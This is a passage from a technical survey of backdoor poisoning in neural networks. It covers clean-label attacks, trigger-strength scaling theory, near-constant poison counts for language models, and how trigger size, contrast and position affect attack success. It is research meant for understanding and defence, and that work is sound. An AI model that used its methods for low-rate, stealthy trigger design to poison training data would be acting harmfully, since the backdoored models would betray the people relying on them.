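If ordinary features keep a network from learning a clean-label trigger, then weakening those features should make the attack work. Turner and colleagues tested this by altering the target-class images before adding the patch. In one version, they used a generative model to move each image a fifth of the way towards an image of another class. In the other, they made small adversarial changes chosen to raise the loss of a separate network they had already trained. They limited the adversarial changes to an average of about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value, and every altered image they inspected still looked like its label.

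With the adversarial changes, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of one class, or 0.15% of the whole set) gave an ASR above 50% for half of the ten classes. Without them, poisoning fewer than 300 images had no useful effect. Larger changes produced a higher ASR. The attack still worked, though less well, when Turner and colleagues computed the changes on a network with a different architecture, trained on a different dataset, so it doesn't depend on the details of one network.

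They also measured what the network had learned from the altered images. The training loss on 300 poisoned pictures of automobiles was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but the loss on the same pictures without the patch stayed high throughout training. The network was relying on the patch and had not learned to recognise the altered content. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network got every test image of that class wrong unless it had the patch. This is the same extreme simplicity bias seen with the digit-and-photograph collages, and it appeared here once every example of the class contained the simple feature.

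A control experiment with random noise helps explain why the adversarial changes work so well. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images made the attack more effective, but adding a lot made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise leaves so little content that a weak link between patch and label is enough to fit the image, and that link is then too weak to override the clear content of a test image. Adversarial changes add features of another class, which the patch has to outweigh during training. In the counting example, heavy noise moves *x* from +1 to 0, while an adversarial change moves it towards −1 for the network but leaves it at +1 for a person. The altered images therefore resemble dirty-label images to the network.

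This confirms a prediction of the shortcut account, that triggers become more effective as the rest of the image becomes harder to classify. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on the trigger because the trigger is simple. Every condition used the same patch, so a more complicated trigger might have worked too.

### Choosing harder examples

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, found a similar effect in text without adding adversarial noise. They propose that how easily a model learns a trigger is relative to the features of the examples that carry it. Their attack is clean-label, and the trigger is a sentence-length prompt placed before the text, such as a question about its sentiment. To choose which texts to poison, they trained a clean model and computed, for each text from the target class,

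ΔL = (score for the target class) − (average score for the other classes).

They then poisoned the texts with the lowest ΔL. These texts have the correct label, but their wording gives the model the least evidence for that label.

Xie and colleagues' baseline attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.8%, but parts of the trigger, or ordinary prompts that resembled it, often activated the backdoor too. They added correctly labeled training examples that contained only part of the trigger, which made the fragments poor predictors of the target class. The ASR fell to 30.7%. Choosing the texts with the least evidence for their labels raised it to 77.3%. When they also searched for a trigger that the model already associated with the target label, the ASR reached 100%.

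The rise from 30.7% to 77.3% is the clearest evidence here for competition, because only the choice of texts changed while the method and labels stayed the same. However, this is a single ablation, and the benefit was smaller when the model trained on only a few examples, with the ASR rising from 40.4% to 53.3%. With both improvements, poisoning 1% of the target class in a set of film reviews gave an ASR of about 85%, while the baseline with the extra training examples reached about 20%. Because this comparison changes both the texts and the trigger, it cannot show how much each contributed.

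Clean-label poisoning has become more effective since Turner and colleagues' work. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that later attacks reach high success at very small poison rates, and that clean-label attacks in general work by changing how the network represents the poisoned images. The plain patch therefore fails because it is weak evidence competing with strong evidence, and correct labels alone do not protect a dataset.

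### A trigger that is already in the images

An attacker can also leave the images alone and change only the labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack on CIFAR-10 whose trigger is a high weighted sum of the pixels in a 3-by-3 corner of the image, a feature nobody would notice by eye. The attacker relabels the 5% of the training set where this sum is highest. An earlier attack, which the paper reviews, relabelled images that contained a certain combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light.

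Like the ten exceptions in the counting example, the relabelled images have content that suggests a different label from the one assigned, so they keep changing the weights until the network learns a rule or memorises them. A 20-layer ResNet learned the rule, giving the attacker's label to 89.9% of test images from other classes that naturally had a high sum. The rate was 48.2% for other images whose sum the attacker raised with a tiny change to the corner. For a small vision transformer, the two rates were 62.7% and 39.1%.

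The network learned this feature much less easily than an added patch. With 2% of the whole set poisoned (about 1,000 images), the attack failed on most of the images the attacker changed. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 images for a dirty-label patch. One likely reason is that the patch is either present or absent, while the sum varies continuously. Images just below the threshold keep their true labels, so the network has to place the boundary precisely.

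When the researchers optimised the pixel weights so that a smaller change could activate the trigger, the network responded less reliably to images that naturally had the feature. They suggest that the optimised pattern is more complicated and therefore harder to learn precisely. This is a guess, because they did not measure the complexity of either pattern.

Models of program code learn trigger-like features without any tampering. In *Securing Code Understanding*, every trigger reconstructed from a normally trained model and checked against its training data contained at least one token that was unusually common alongside the target label or word. Removing that token weakened the trigger far more than removing the others. Used alone, the tokens most strongly associated with the target worked only slightly better than random ones. The natural triggers were also weaker than deliberately planted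 ones, as one would expect when ordinary features already explain the correct labels.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

In the counting example, the push behind each feature is easy to calculate. For real networks, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate something similar with their measure of feature strength. They define a feature as any function that assigns 1 to inputs that have some property and 0 to all others. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have the feature, when the training set contained exactly *k* examples with the feature and did not include the example being tested. The output is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

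s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

By this measure, "sky" or "grass" is a weak feature, and a rare dog breed is a strong one because accuracy on the breed improves quickly with each new picture of it.

To estimate g(k) for a known trigger, they grouped their 100,000 models by the number of poisoned images in each model's random half of the data, then averaged the outputs within each group. They also needed a method that covers all features at once, because a defender doesn't know the trigger. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's output on it from which training examples were included, with one weight per training example. A feature's strength is then approximately the average weight of the training examples that have it minus the average weight of those that don't, using the formulas for examples with the feature. On poisoned images, this estimate closely tracked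 the direct one.

Their defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature among those that occur in the same number of examples. In a successful attack, by definition, the model's margin for the target label on triggered inputs is low without poisoned examples and high with all of them, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

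Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption in eight attacks by testing whether the estimated strength separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. In seven attacks, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.0. Two of these seven were plain clean-label attacks, which only partly succeeded. One of them, with a poison rate of 5%, reduced accuracy on triggered test images from about 87% to 72%. The 5% is presumably a share of the target class, because the other rate they tried, 10%, would use up an entire class if it were a share of the whole set. With adversarial changes to the poisoned images, accuracy fell to 42% at the same rate. A trigger can thus be the strongest of the features that occur equally rarely and still affect predictions less than ordinary features that occur far more often.

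The AUC was only 0.61 on the eighth attack, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poison rate. A random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that the model fully learned the backdoor, and one more image changed nothing. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero even though the attack worked very well. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. The argument for the assumption guarantees a steep rise somewhere between no poisoned examples and all of them, but the method measures the slope at only one point. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate cannot be sure of choosing a point where the rise is steep.

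The assumption could also fail because of the data. A dataset with many rare but distinctive groups, such as the dog breeds, contains natural features that may be stronger than a mediocre trigger. An attacker who accepts a lower ASR could use such a trigger, and a defence that removes the strongest features would then discard the rare breeds and keep the trigger.

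## How strong a trigger must be for a given poison rate

In the counting example, the patch was either present or absent. A real trigger also has a strength α. The extra strength needed to make up for a lower poison rate depends on whether the network's internal features adapt to the data during training.

### Why strength counts twice

In a simple example, images labeled +1 cluster around a point μ, and images labeled −1 cluster around −μ. The attacker adds a trigger αv to some of the +1 images and changes their labels to −1. Here v is a unit vector perpendicular to μ, such as a brightening of a few corner pixels that is unrelated to the class. The poisoned images make up a fraction p of the whole training set. A linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of its score w·x.

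If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves them along the average of each image multiplied by its label. A clean image contributes μ on average, whichever class it belongs to, because the two minus signs cancel. A poisoned image contributes −(μ + αv). After one step, the weights are therefore proportional to

w = (1 − 2p)·μ − pα·v.

The classifier now has a weight of −pα on the trigger direction. When the attacker adds αv to a new image, the score changes by that weight times the strength of the trigger:

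−pα × α = −pα².

A stronger trigger produces a larger gradient in training and also has a larger effect on the score at test time, whereas the number of poisoned images matters only in training. A typical image of the +1 class has the score (1 − 2p)|μ|² without the trigger, so the attack works on it when pα² is larger than that. If |μ| is 1 and the attacker poisons 1% of the set, α has to exceed about 10. At 0.01%, it has to exceed about 100. For small p, the required α is roughly proportional to p^(−1/2).

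The same product appears in an earlier theory for a network that learns its own filters. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of separate patches. One patch of each image contains one of *K* equally common features that indicate the class, and the other patches contain noise. The attacker overwrites a noise patch with the trigger. Li and Liu describe training as a race in which each feature gets its gradient from 1/K of the images and the trigger gets its gradient from the poisoned ones. They prove that the network ends up with high clean accuracy and a high ASR if pα² is much larger than 1/K, where α is the length of the trigger relative to the length of a feature. A weaker trigger is therefore enough in a dataset with many features, because each feature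 is rarer.

This is a sufficient condition, so it doesn't give the weakest trigger that would work. The proof also assumes that the trigger is at right angles to every feature. Li and Liu tested the idea of a race on CIFAR-10, with a *BadNets* patch on 5% of the images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five epochs (passes over the training data). Wu and colleagues had found the opposite for the same kind of patch and suspected that the cause was data augmentation, which the theory does not include. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) instead studies the average loss of a backdoored model on clean and poisoned data, without following training step by step.

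### Lazy training and feature learning

Seddik and Seddik worked out what happens when training reaches the minimum loss. Their clean data also form two Gaussian clouds, centered at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. They train with squared loss on unlimited data and define the poison rate π as a share of the source class, the class the attacker takes images from. With two equal classes, π = 1% is 0.5% of the whole training set.

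The distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, in standard deviations of the noise, is S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), so the accuracy without poisoning is Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trigger of strength α moves an image by αT standard deviations, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

In the lazy regime, they model the network as a linear classifier. When poisoned images are rare, its attack success rate is

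ASR = Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2) ), with e = πα²T².

The product πα² from the single gradient step has survived full training, but its effect now levels off as *e* grows. Solving for the strength that reaches a target rate *a* gives

α = (1/T) · √( 2κ / ((1 − κ)π) ), with κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a)) / (1 + 2S²).

Suppose S = 1.5 (a clean accuracy of 93%), T = 1 and the target ASR is 90%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, κ is 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5 = 0.76, and 2κ/(1 − κ) is about 6.3. At π = 1% the trigger needs a strength of √(6.3/0.01), or about 25. At π = 0.01% it needs about 251. Both shifts are much larger than the distance between the centres of the two classes, which is three standard deviations.

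To model feature learning, Seddik and Seddik add one quadratic neuron to the classifier:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The neuron measures how far an image extends along a direction *u*, squares the result and adds it to the score with weight β/2. They point *u* in the direction that picks up the trigger best amid the noise, and then train *w*, β and *c*. On clean data β comes out as zero. Poisoned images make it negative, at first in proportion to πα²T². A triggered image extends about αT along *u*, so the neuron lowers its score by an amount proportional to

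πα²T² × α²T² = πα⁴T⁴.

Strength still counts twice, but as a square each time. The formula for the ASR keeps its form, with e/(e + 2) replaced by ϱ/(ϱ + 4) and ϱ = πα⁴T⁴, and the required strength becomes

α = (1/T) · ( 4κ / ((1 − κ)π) )^(1/4).

| Poison rate π (share of the source class) | Strength needed, lazy training | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

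Both formulas are approximations for very small π. At a poison rate of 1%, the exact weights give a required strength of about 8 instead of 6 for feature learning, while the 25 for lazy training hardly changes. The gap between the regimes grows as the poison rate falls, because cutting the rate a hundredfold requires a trigger 10 times as strong in lazy training but only 3.2 times as strong in feature learning.

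In both regimes, the ASR cannot exceed Φ((1 + S²)/S), about 98.5% in this example, because a stronger trigger doesn't remove the ordinary variation among images along μ. Clean accuracy also stays the same in both, except for terms of order π², because the accuracies on the two classes shift in proportion to π but in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel. At π = 1%, the source class loses about 0.3 percentage points and the target class gains as many, so a defender who checked the classes separately would see little evidence of the backdoor.

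A real network has to learn *u*, so Seddik and Seddik also trained it together with the other weights, at a poison rate of 10%. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger when the trigger was 4 standard deviations strong, and 64% at a strength of 16. Both are enough for the neuron to need a weaker trigger than a linear classifier does, which happens once the overlap exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum. That threshold is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%. A frozen random direction among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an overlap of about 2%, which is why they treat a lazy neuron as no better than a linear classifier.

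### The experiments on image data

Seddik and Seddik compared the formulas with three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For their main comparison, they estimated the mean and covariance of each pair, drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with those values, and searched for the trigger strength that gave an ASR of 60% or 90%. As the poison rate rose from 1% to 36% of the source class, the required strength fell with slopes close to −1/4 and −1/2 on logarithmic axes, as predicted. This confirms the algebra for realistic covariances, but the formulas may not hold for real photographs, which don't follow Gaussian distributions.

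They also trained a neural network in a lazy mode and a feature-learning mode, and the feature-learning mode needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate on all three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of π = 1% and a trigger strength of α = 3, the attack success rate was 97% with feature learning and 28% in the lazy mode. On MNIST, with π = 1% and α = 1, it was 97% with feature learning and 15% in the lazy mode.

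In theory the two regimes have equal clean accuracy, but in this comparison the feature learners scored 97% against 85% on MNIST and 71% against 66% on CIFAR-10. Because they were better classifiers overall, their higher ASR may be partly due to something other than the trigger detector in the formula. The results support the direction of the effect more strongly than the exponent of 1/4.

### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

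So far the attacker has used the same trigger strength in training and at test time, but in practice the two can differ. A sticker on a stop sign is limited in size, while the trigger in the training images can be as strong as the attacker likes. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fixed the test strength and varied only the training strength. Their theory covers linear classifiers on the same kind of Gaussian clouds, but with a limited number of training examples, comparable to the number of input dimensions. They define the poison rate φ as a share of the whole training set.

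They find that the ASR rises with the training strength up to a peak and then falls. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, the classifier's weight on the trigger direction is largest at the strength α\* given by

α\*² = (1 + τg₁) / ( τφ·g₂·(1 + τ(1 − φ)g₁) ).

Here g₁ = μᵀRμ and g₂ = vᵀRv, with R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹. The penalty on large weights is λ, and τ is a number that depends on the penalty, the covariance and how many examples there are per dimension. The formula becomes much simpler when few images are poisoned, the penalty is small and the data have the same standard deviation *s* all along the trigger direction. The peak is then near

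α\* ≈ s/√φ.

With 5% of the set poisoned, that is about 4.5 standard deviations.

This does not conflict with the budget curves, because Seddik and Seddik let the test trigger grow along with the training trigger. Their linear model contains the same peak. For rare poisoning and T = 1, its weight on the trigger direction is proportional to

πα / (1 + πα²/2).

The weight on the trigger grows with its strength α until α = √(2/π), then shrinks, because a very strong trigger already separates the poisoned images from the rest and a small weight is enough to fit them. The trigger's effect at test time is this weight times the test strength, so it keeps rising if the test trigger also has strength α, but shrinks past that point if the test strength stays fixed. The table gives the push towards the target label at π = 1%, as a percentage of the largest push the linear model allows.

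| Training strength α | Test trigger equally strong | Test trigger fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 11% |
| 14 | 50% | 18% |
| 25 | 76% | 15% |
| 50 | 93% | 9% |

The maximum in the right-hand column is at √(2/0.01), or about 14.1. Poisoning π = 1% of one class poisons φ = 0.5% of the set, so the simplified formula s/√φ gives the same number, and the two papers' linear models are consistent.

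Flynn and colleagues also prove that a peak exists for other losses, including the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), where the trigger weight eventually falls roughly as (log α)/α. A higher poison rate increases the weight on a weak training trigger but can reduce the weight on a very strong one.

They also found that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the trigger used in training. A faint trigger leaves the poisoned images looking like ordinary members of the source class with false labels, which weakens what the classifier learns about the class difference. With a strong trigger, the classifier can tell the poisoned images from clean ones, and its weight along μ recovers. With unlimited data, the larger weight would not change accuracy because it mostly rescales the weights, which fits the constant clean accuracy in the Gaussian model of Seddik and Seddik. With limited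 data, the weights also contain random errors, which matter less when the weight along μ is larger. For a logistic classifier on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles, with about 9,600 training images and 3,072 input values, Flynn and colleagues calculate that these errors account for about 20% of the variance of the output.

To test whether these results hold beyond linear classifiers, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on the same two classes. They added a 2 by 2 pixel patch to the top left corner of 5% of the images and changed those images' labels from airplane to automobile. They tried twenty training strengths from 0 to 1.5. The strength α is the length of the whole added vector, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The test strength stayed at 0.5, which changes each of the patch's twelve colour values by about 0.14. They ran each setting 25 times with different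 splits of the data. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while the ASR peaked and then declined, as in the linear theory. They repeated the sweep with other test strengths to check that the shape of the curves did not depend on this choice.

The experiment covers only one small patch, one poison rate and two classes, but it is evidence against the assumption that a more conspicuous training trigger always produces a stronger backdoor. For a defender, this means that the most dangerous poisoned images may not be the most visible.

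### Directions in which the data vary little

The weight on the trigger depends on the trigger's direction only through g₂, which is largest where the clean data vary least, so the attacker's best choice is the direction with the smallest variance. Clean images have nearly the same value along that direction, so a large weight on it adds little noise to their scores. In a high-variance direction, the same weight would spread the clean scores out and cause errors, which training avoids. Flynn and colleagues also tested this in the ResNet-18, using twenty directions that ranged from the least to the most variable and a trigger strength of 0.5 in training and at test time. The ASR was highest along the low-variance directions.

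Seddik and Seddik state the opposite, that a trigger along a direction of large variance needs less strength because it is already large in units of the noise. Their definition of *T* contradicts this, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then Σ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, and Σ⁻¹ has 0.25 and 4. A trigger along the first coordinate has T = √0.25 = 0.5, and one along the second has T = √4 = 2. Since the required strength is proportional to 1/T, the strengths needed for an ASR of 90% at π = 1% in the earlier example are as follows.

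| Trigger direction | T | Lazy training | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (standard deviation 2) | 0.5 | 50 | 12 |
| Second coordinate (standard deviation 0.5) | 2 | 12.5 | 3 |

Flynn and colleagues found that, in both regimes, a trigger along the low-variance direction needs a quarter of the strength at a given poison rate. The error is in the wording and does not affect the theorems.

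In the image experiments, Seddik and Seddik put the trigger along the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker. By their formula, a trigger must be stronger in this direction than in any other to reach the same ASR at a given poison rate. This makes their MNIST result, an ASR of 97% at π = 1% and α = 1, hard to explain. For a trigger unrelated to the class difference, it would require *T* to be at least 7, so the digits would need a standard deviation of only about 0.14 along the direction in which they vary most. That seems too small, unless Seddik and Seddik scaled the pixel values down.

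### Whether this explains a near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that backdooring language models of very different sizes takes about the same number of malicious documents, even though the larger models train on more data. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for this finding.

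Under their theorem, an attacker who keeps the same trigger needs more poisoned examples as the source class grows. α and *T* stay fixed, so the ASR depends only on π, the poisoned share of the source class. In the example with S = 1.5, a trigger of strength 19 needs π = 0.01%, which is 100 poisoned examples in a source class of a million and 10,000 in a source class of a hundred million. An attacker who used only 100 in the larger class would need a trigger of strength 60. A lazy learner would need a strength of about 2,500, so feature learning makes the dependence on dataset size much weaker, but it does not remove it. An attacker who inserts the same phrase into every poisoned document has no obvious way to make the trigger three times as strong.

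The exponent of 1/4 also comes from using a quadratic neuron. A neuron whose response grew in proportion to the trigger would bring back πα² and the exponent of 1/2. A neuron that stayed at zero until its input passed a threshold would work with a far weaker trigger than either. The trigger would only need to be strong enough to lie beyond nearly all clean inputs, and in a Gaussian cloud that distance grows with the square root of log(1/π). Each hundredfold cut in the poison rate would then require a trigger roughly one standard deviation stronger. This is a rough calculation, not a theorem, but networks with ReLU activations can form such thresholds. The threshold neuron comes closer than the quadratic neuron to requiring only a constant number of poisoned examples.

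The bit-counting argument about the patch gives a constant number because the number of bits needed to describe the rule doesn't depend on how many clean images there are.

A small-scale experiment by Li and Liu is consistent with this. They varied the size of an MNIST training set and the poison rate, changing the rate in steps of one percentage point. The lowest rate that gave an ASR above 95% was 4% with 4,000 images, 3% with 6,000, and 2% with both 8,000 and 10,000. The required share therefore fell by half, while the number of poisoned images stayed between 160 and 200. With only 2,000 images in the set, however, 200 poisoned ones gave an ASR of just 69%.

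Li and Liu take this as support for their theory, but their theorem also sets a condition on the poisoned share, and it would allow a constant number of poisoned images only if the number of distinct features grew along with the dataset. Training time could also explain the result. They kept the other settings unchanged, and if these included the number of epochs, the networks with larger datasets took more gradient steps. The theories that assume unlimited data and complete training don't account for training time. At 10,000 images, the ASR settled above 95% after 18 epochs with 2% poisoned and after 9 epochs with 10% poisoned, so learning took twice as long with a fifth as many poisoned images, while their theory suggests a fivefold difference.

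### What the models leave out

All three theories describe dirty-label attacks, and their formulas don't apply to clean-label poisoning. Each also covers only two classes and a trigger that the attacker adds to the input or pastes over part of it. For text, it isn't clear what value α should have.

None of the models includes data augmentation. Seddik and Seddik also assume unlimited data, so their model cannot memorise individual poisoned images instead of learning the trigger. Their lazy learner is weaker than many real ones. A single frozen neuron may miss the trigger, but a wide network has many thousands of random neurons, which together can represent quadratic functions that a linear classifier cannot. The advantage of feature learning over a wide lazy network could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

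The models also treat strength as the only thing that makes a trigger easy to learn. For a linear classifier or a single neuron, a square and a set of scattered pixels are equally easy to learn if they have the same norm and the data vary equally in both directions. If a real network learns the square from fewer examples, these formulas cannot explain why.

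## Trigger size, contrast, position and poison rate in experiments

The scaling theories describe a trigger by its direction and its strength α. A real patch can reach a given strength by being large or by contrasting sharply with what it covers, and it also has a colour and a position. Most attack papers vary one or two of these properties and each fixes the rest differently, so their results are hard to compare. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) varied size, colour, position and poison rate together.

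### Thousands of poisoned networks

One group of researchers tested square patches as triggers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They enlarged the images to between 64 and 224 pixels a side, then added a black, white or green patch in the middle or in one of the four corners. The patch's side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the whole training set, always with false labels, and trained four architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) five times in each setting. They report 11,120 backdoored networks, including 320 for two less visible triggers. That total seems to include 1,200 networks with green patches on MNIST, which they say they left out because the digits have only one colour channel, so the actual number is probably about 9,900.

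Unlike Turner and colleagues, they include test images of the target class in the ASR, so it is at least about 10% on the two ten-class datasets and about 0.5% on TinyImageNet.

The study's main limit is that it covers only transfer learning. All the networks had already learned to classify other photographs. In three of the four architectures, Abad and colleagues kept the old weights fixed and trained only the last layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. Many people build classifiers this way because it takes little data and computation. When all the layers are trained, a network can develop a detector for the patch, like the filters Gu and colleagues found in their digit classifier. A last layer trained on fixed features can use only the information about the patch that those features already capture.

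With AlexNet, training only the last layer gave an ASR of nearly zero. The backdoor started to work when Abad and colleagues unfroze all three fully connected layers at the end of the network, so they used that version in the main comparison. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, but they infer this from the gradual unfreezing rather than from a comparison with networks that started from random weights.

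### Size

Larger patches gave a much higher attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR-10, with a black patch in the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images, the ResNet's ASR was 40% when the patch's side was 6% of the image's and more than 90% when it was 8%. For AlexNet on MNIST, white patches of 4% and 6% left the ASR at its baseline, while a patch of 8% raised it to up to 80%. Raising the poison rate helped a lot when the patch was small but hardly mattered when it was large. Abad and colleagues conclude that size contributes more to the ASR than the poison rate does.

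This conclusion depends partly on the ranges tested. The experiments doubled the side of the patch and quadrupled the poison rate. Doubling the side of a patch with a uniform colour doubles the length of the added vector, so in a linear model, where the product πα² matters, each change multiplies the product by four. With a quadratic neuron, where πα⁴ matters, the change in size multiplies it by 16. The theories therefore also predict that size will matter at least as much as the poison rate over these ranges. The poison rate also appears to matter less because, once a large patch works on nearly every image, more poisoned images can hardly improve it.

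Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about size in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the trigger from 2 by 2 pixels to 5 by 5 raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%. Several attacks still worked with a single-pixel trigger, as long as the pixel was fully opaque and the attacker could accept a loss of up to 5% in clean accuracy. The strongest reached an ASR of 99.7%, and another reached 90%.

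The trigger sizes in the two studies overlap only between 6% and 8% of the image's width, since patches of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image span 6% to 16%. Success could rise steeply up to about that point and then level off, but the single-pixel trigger, at only 3% of the width, shows that this cannot be the whole explanation.

The training procedure probably matters more. In *TrojanZoo*, the attacker trains the network and can change all of its layers. There, the *BadNets* attack reached an ASR of 90% with an opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels on images of 224 by 224 pixels from ten ImageNet classes. Abad and colleagues enlarged their TinyImageNet images to the same size, but their smallest patches, about 9 by 9 pixels, had an ASR near zero in the corners. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes, so freezing the features may not explain the whole gap.

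The starting weights appear to matter less than whether layers are frozen. In a comparison by Pang and colleagues, the *BadNets* attack had an ASR of 72.4% when the attacker retrained a clean network and 76.9% when the attacker trained one from scratch. This difference is small compared with the one between trainable and frozen layers in AlexNet.

### When a larger trigger does worse

Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, found that enlarging the trigger weakened the attack in one case. They attacked self-driving systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The trigger is a sticker on a vehicle, meant to make the system draw too small a box around that vehicle. Their ASR is the share of boxes that shrink, so it is not directly comparable with a classifier's ASR.

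| Trigger size (pixels) | 15% of training data poisoned | 20% of training data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| 20 by 20 | 62.4% | 84.0% |

These systems use the camera image only where a laser pulse landed. The pulses are sparse and land in different places each time, so the network receives a few scattered pixels of the sticker that change from image to image. Chaturvedi and colleagues reduce this problem by placing the sticker where the pulses are densest and making it a single colour, so that it looks the same wherever they land. They suggest that a larger sticker varies more between images, which weakens the link between sticker and label.

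They did not measure this variation, but two other results support the explanation. When they changed the colour of a few of the sticker's pixels, the ASR fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. They also tried three earlier attacks, designed without the laser sampling in mind. On the system with sparse sampling, two of these had an ASR of 49.5% and 46.7%. On another system, which uses the camera image more continuously, the same two reached 95.5% and 92.0%. (The third failed on both.)

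In the shortcut explanation, the sticker remains perfectly predictive, since every vehicle that carries it has a false box. It becomes less available, however, because a trigger that looks different each time is in effect several rarer triggers. This differs from the decline that Flynn and colleagues found for very strong training triggers. They kept the test trigger fixed, while Chaturvedi and colleagues enlarged the sticker in both training and testing.

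### Contrast, shape and colour

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues found that contrast had a much larger effect than size. A patch with transparency 0 replaces the pixels beneath it, and one with transparency 0.8 supplies 20% of the final colour. With a 3×3-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency exceeded 0.6. Two attacks were less sensitive. One optimises the network's internal response to the trigger instead of its final answer, and the other optimises the trigger pattern and the network together.

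A single strength α cannot easily account for this. Lowering the transparency from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles the length of the added vector. Enlarging a patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 multiplies it by 2.5, but this had little effect on the ASR. One possible reason is that each filter in a convolutional network covers only a few pixels at a time. Higher contrast makes individual filters respond more strongly than they do to ordinary image content, while a larger patch only makes more filters respond. This explanation is a guess that Pang and colleagues did not test.

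On the larger ImageNet pictures, the *BadNets* attack had an ASR of 90% with an opaque 3 by 3 patch but 11.4% with a 7 by 7 patch at a transparency of 0.8, even though the faint patch covered more than five times the area. Ranking the two patches by α also gives the correct order, because the smaller patch adds a vector about twice as long.

Pang and colleagues also tested shape by scattering nine pixels at random positions instead of grouping them in a square. The scattered pixels worked better for three of the five attacks, raising the ASR of *BadNets* from 72.4% to 97.6%. The other two attacks already had an ASR of 100% with the square and lost a few points. So a trigger's shape can matter a lot in a real network, though it would not in a linear model with equal variance in every direction.

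They explain the improvement by the larger number of patterns available to an attacker who optimises the trigger. That cannot be the reason for *BadNets*, which does not optimise its trigger. Flynn and colleagues' result on low-variance directions suggests another explanation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the brightness of a whole block varies a lot between clean images, while a single pixel seldom differs much from its neighbours. A network could therefore put a large weight on that difference without making errors on clean images.

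The effect of colour depended mostly on what was under the patch. MNIST images have black corners, so a black patch there changes almost nothing, and the ASR was low. A white patch in the same place worked well. On CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 0.5%, GoogLeNet had an ASR of about 10% with a small black patch and almost 90% with a small white one. Those two patches were in different corners, but white also did better than black when both were in the same corner. On TinyImageNet, green worked best. Abad and colleagues conclude that no colour is best everywhere. The MNIST results suggest that it is more useful to consider how much the patch differs from the pixels that clean images normally have there.

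### Position in training

The best position also depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches of 4% and 6% worked about equally well in all four corners and worse in the middle, where the ASR was around 10% for every network except AlexNet. At 8%, the position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, the ASR was near zero in the corners in most cases and rose sharply when the patch moved to the middle.

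On MNIST, a patch probably works better in a corner because corners hold only background, while a patch in the middle covers part of the digit and has to compete with it. Abad and colleagues attribute the TinyImageNet result to its objects often being off centre, unlike those in the other two sets. This would remove the advantage of the corners, but it does not explain why the middle should be so much better. If objects could be anywhere, a patch should do about equally well everywhere.

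The effect of position is also surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image and should find a patch wherever it is. Abad and colleagues take their results as a sign that such networks sometimes use a feature's absolute position.

### A learned trigger in the wrong place

Those comparisons all used the same trigger position in training and testing. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, separated learning a trigger from activating it by training networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey 3 by 3 pixel square in a fixed place and then changing only the test images. The ASR was 100% with the square in its usual place and fell below 50% when the square was moved by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width.

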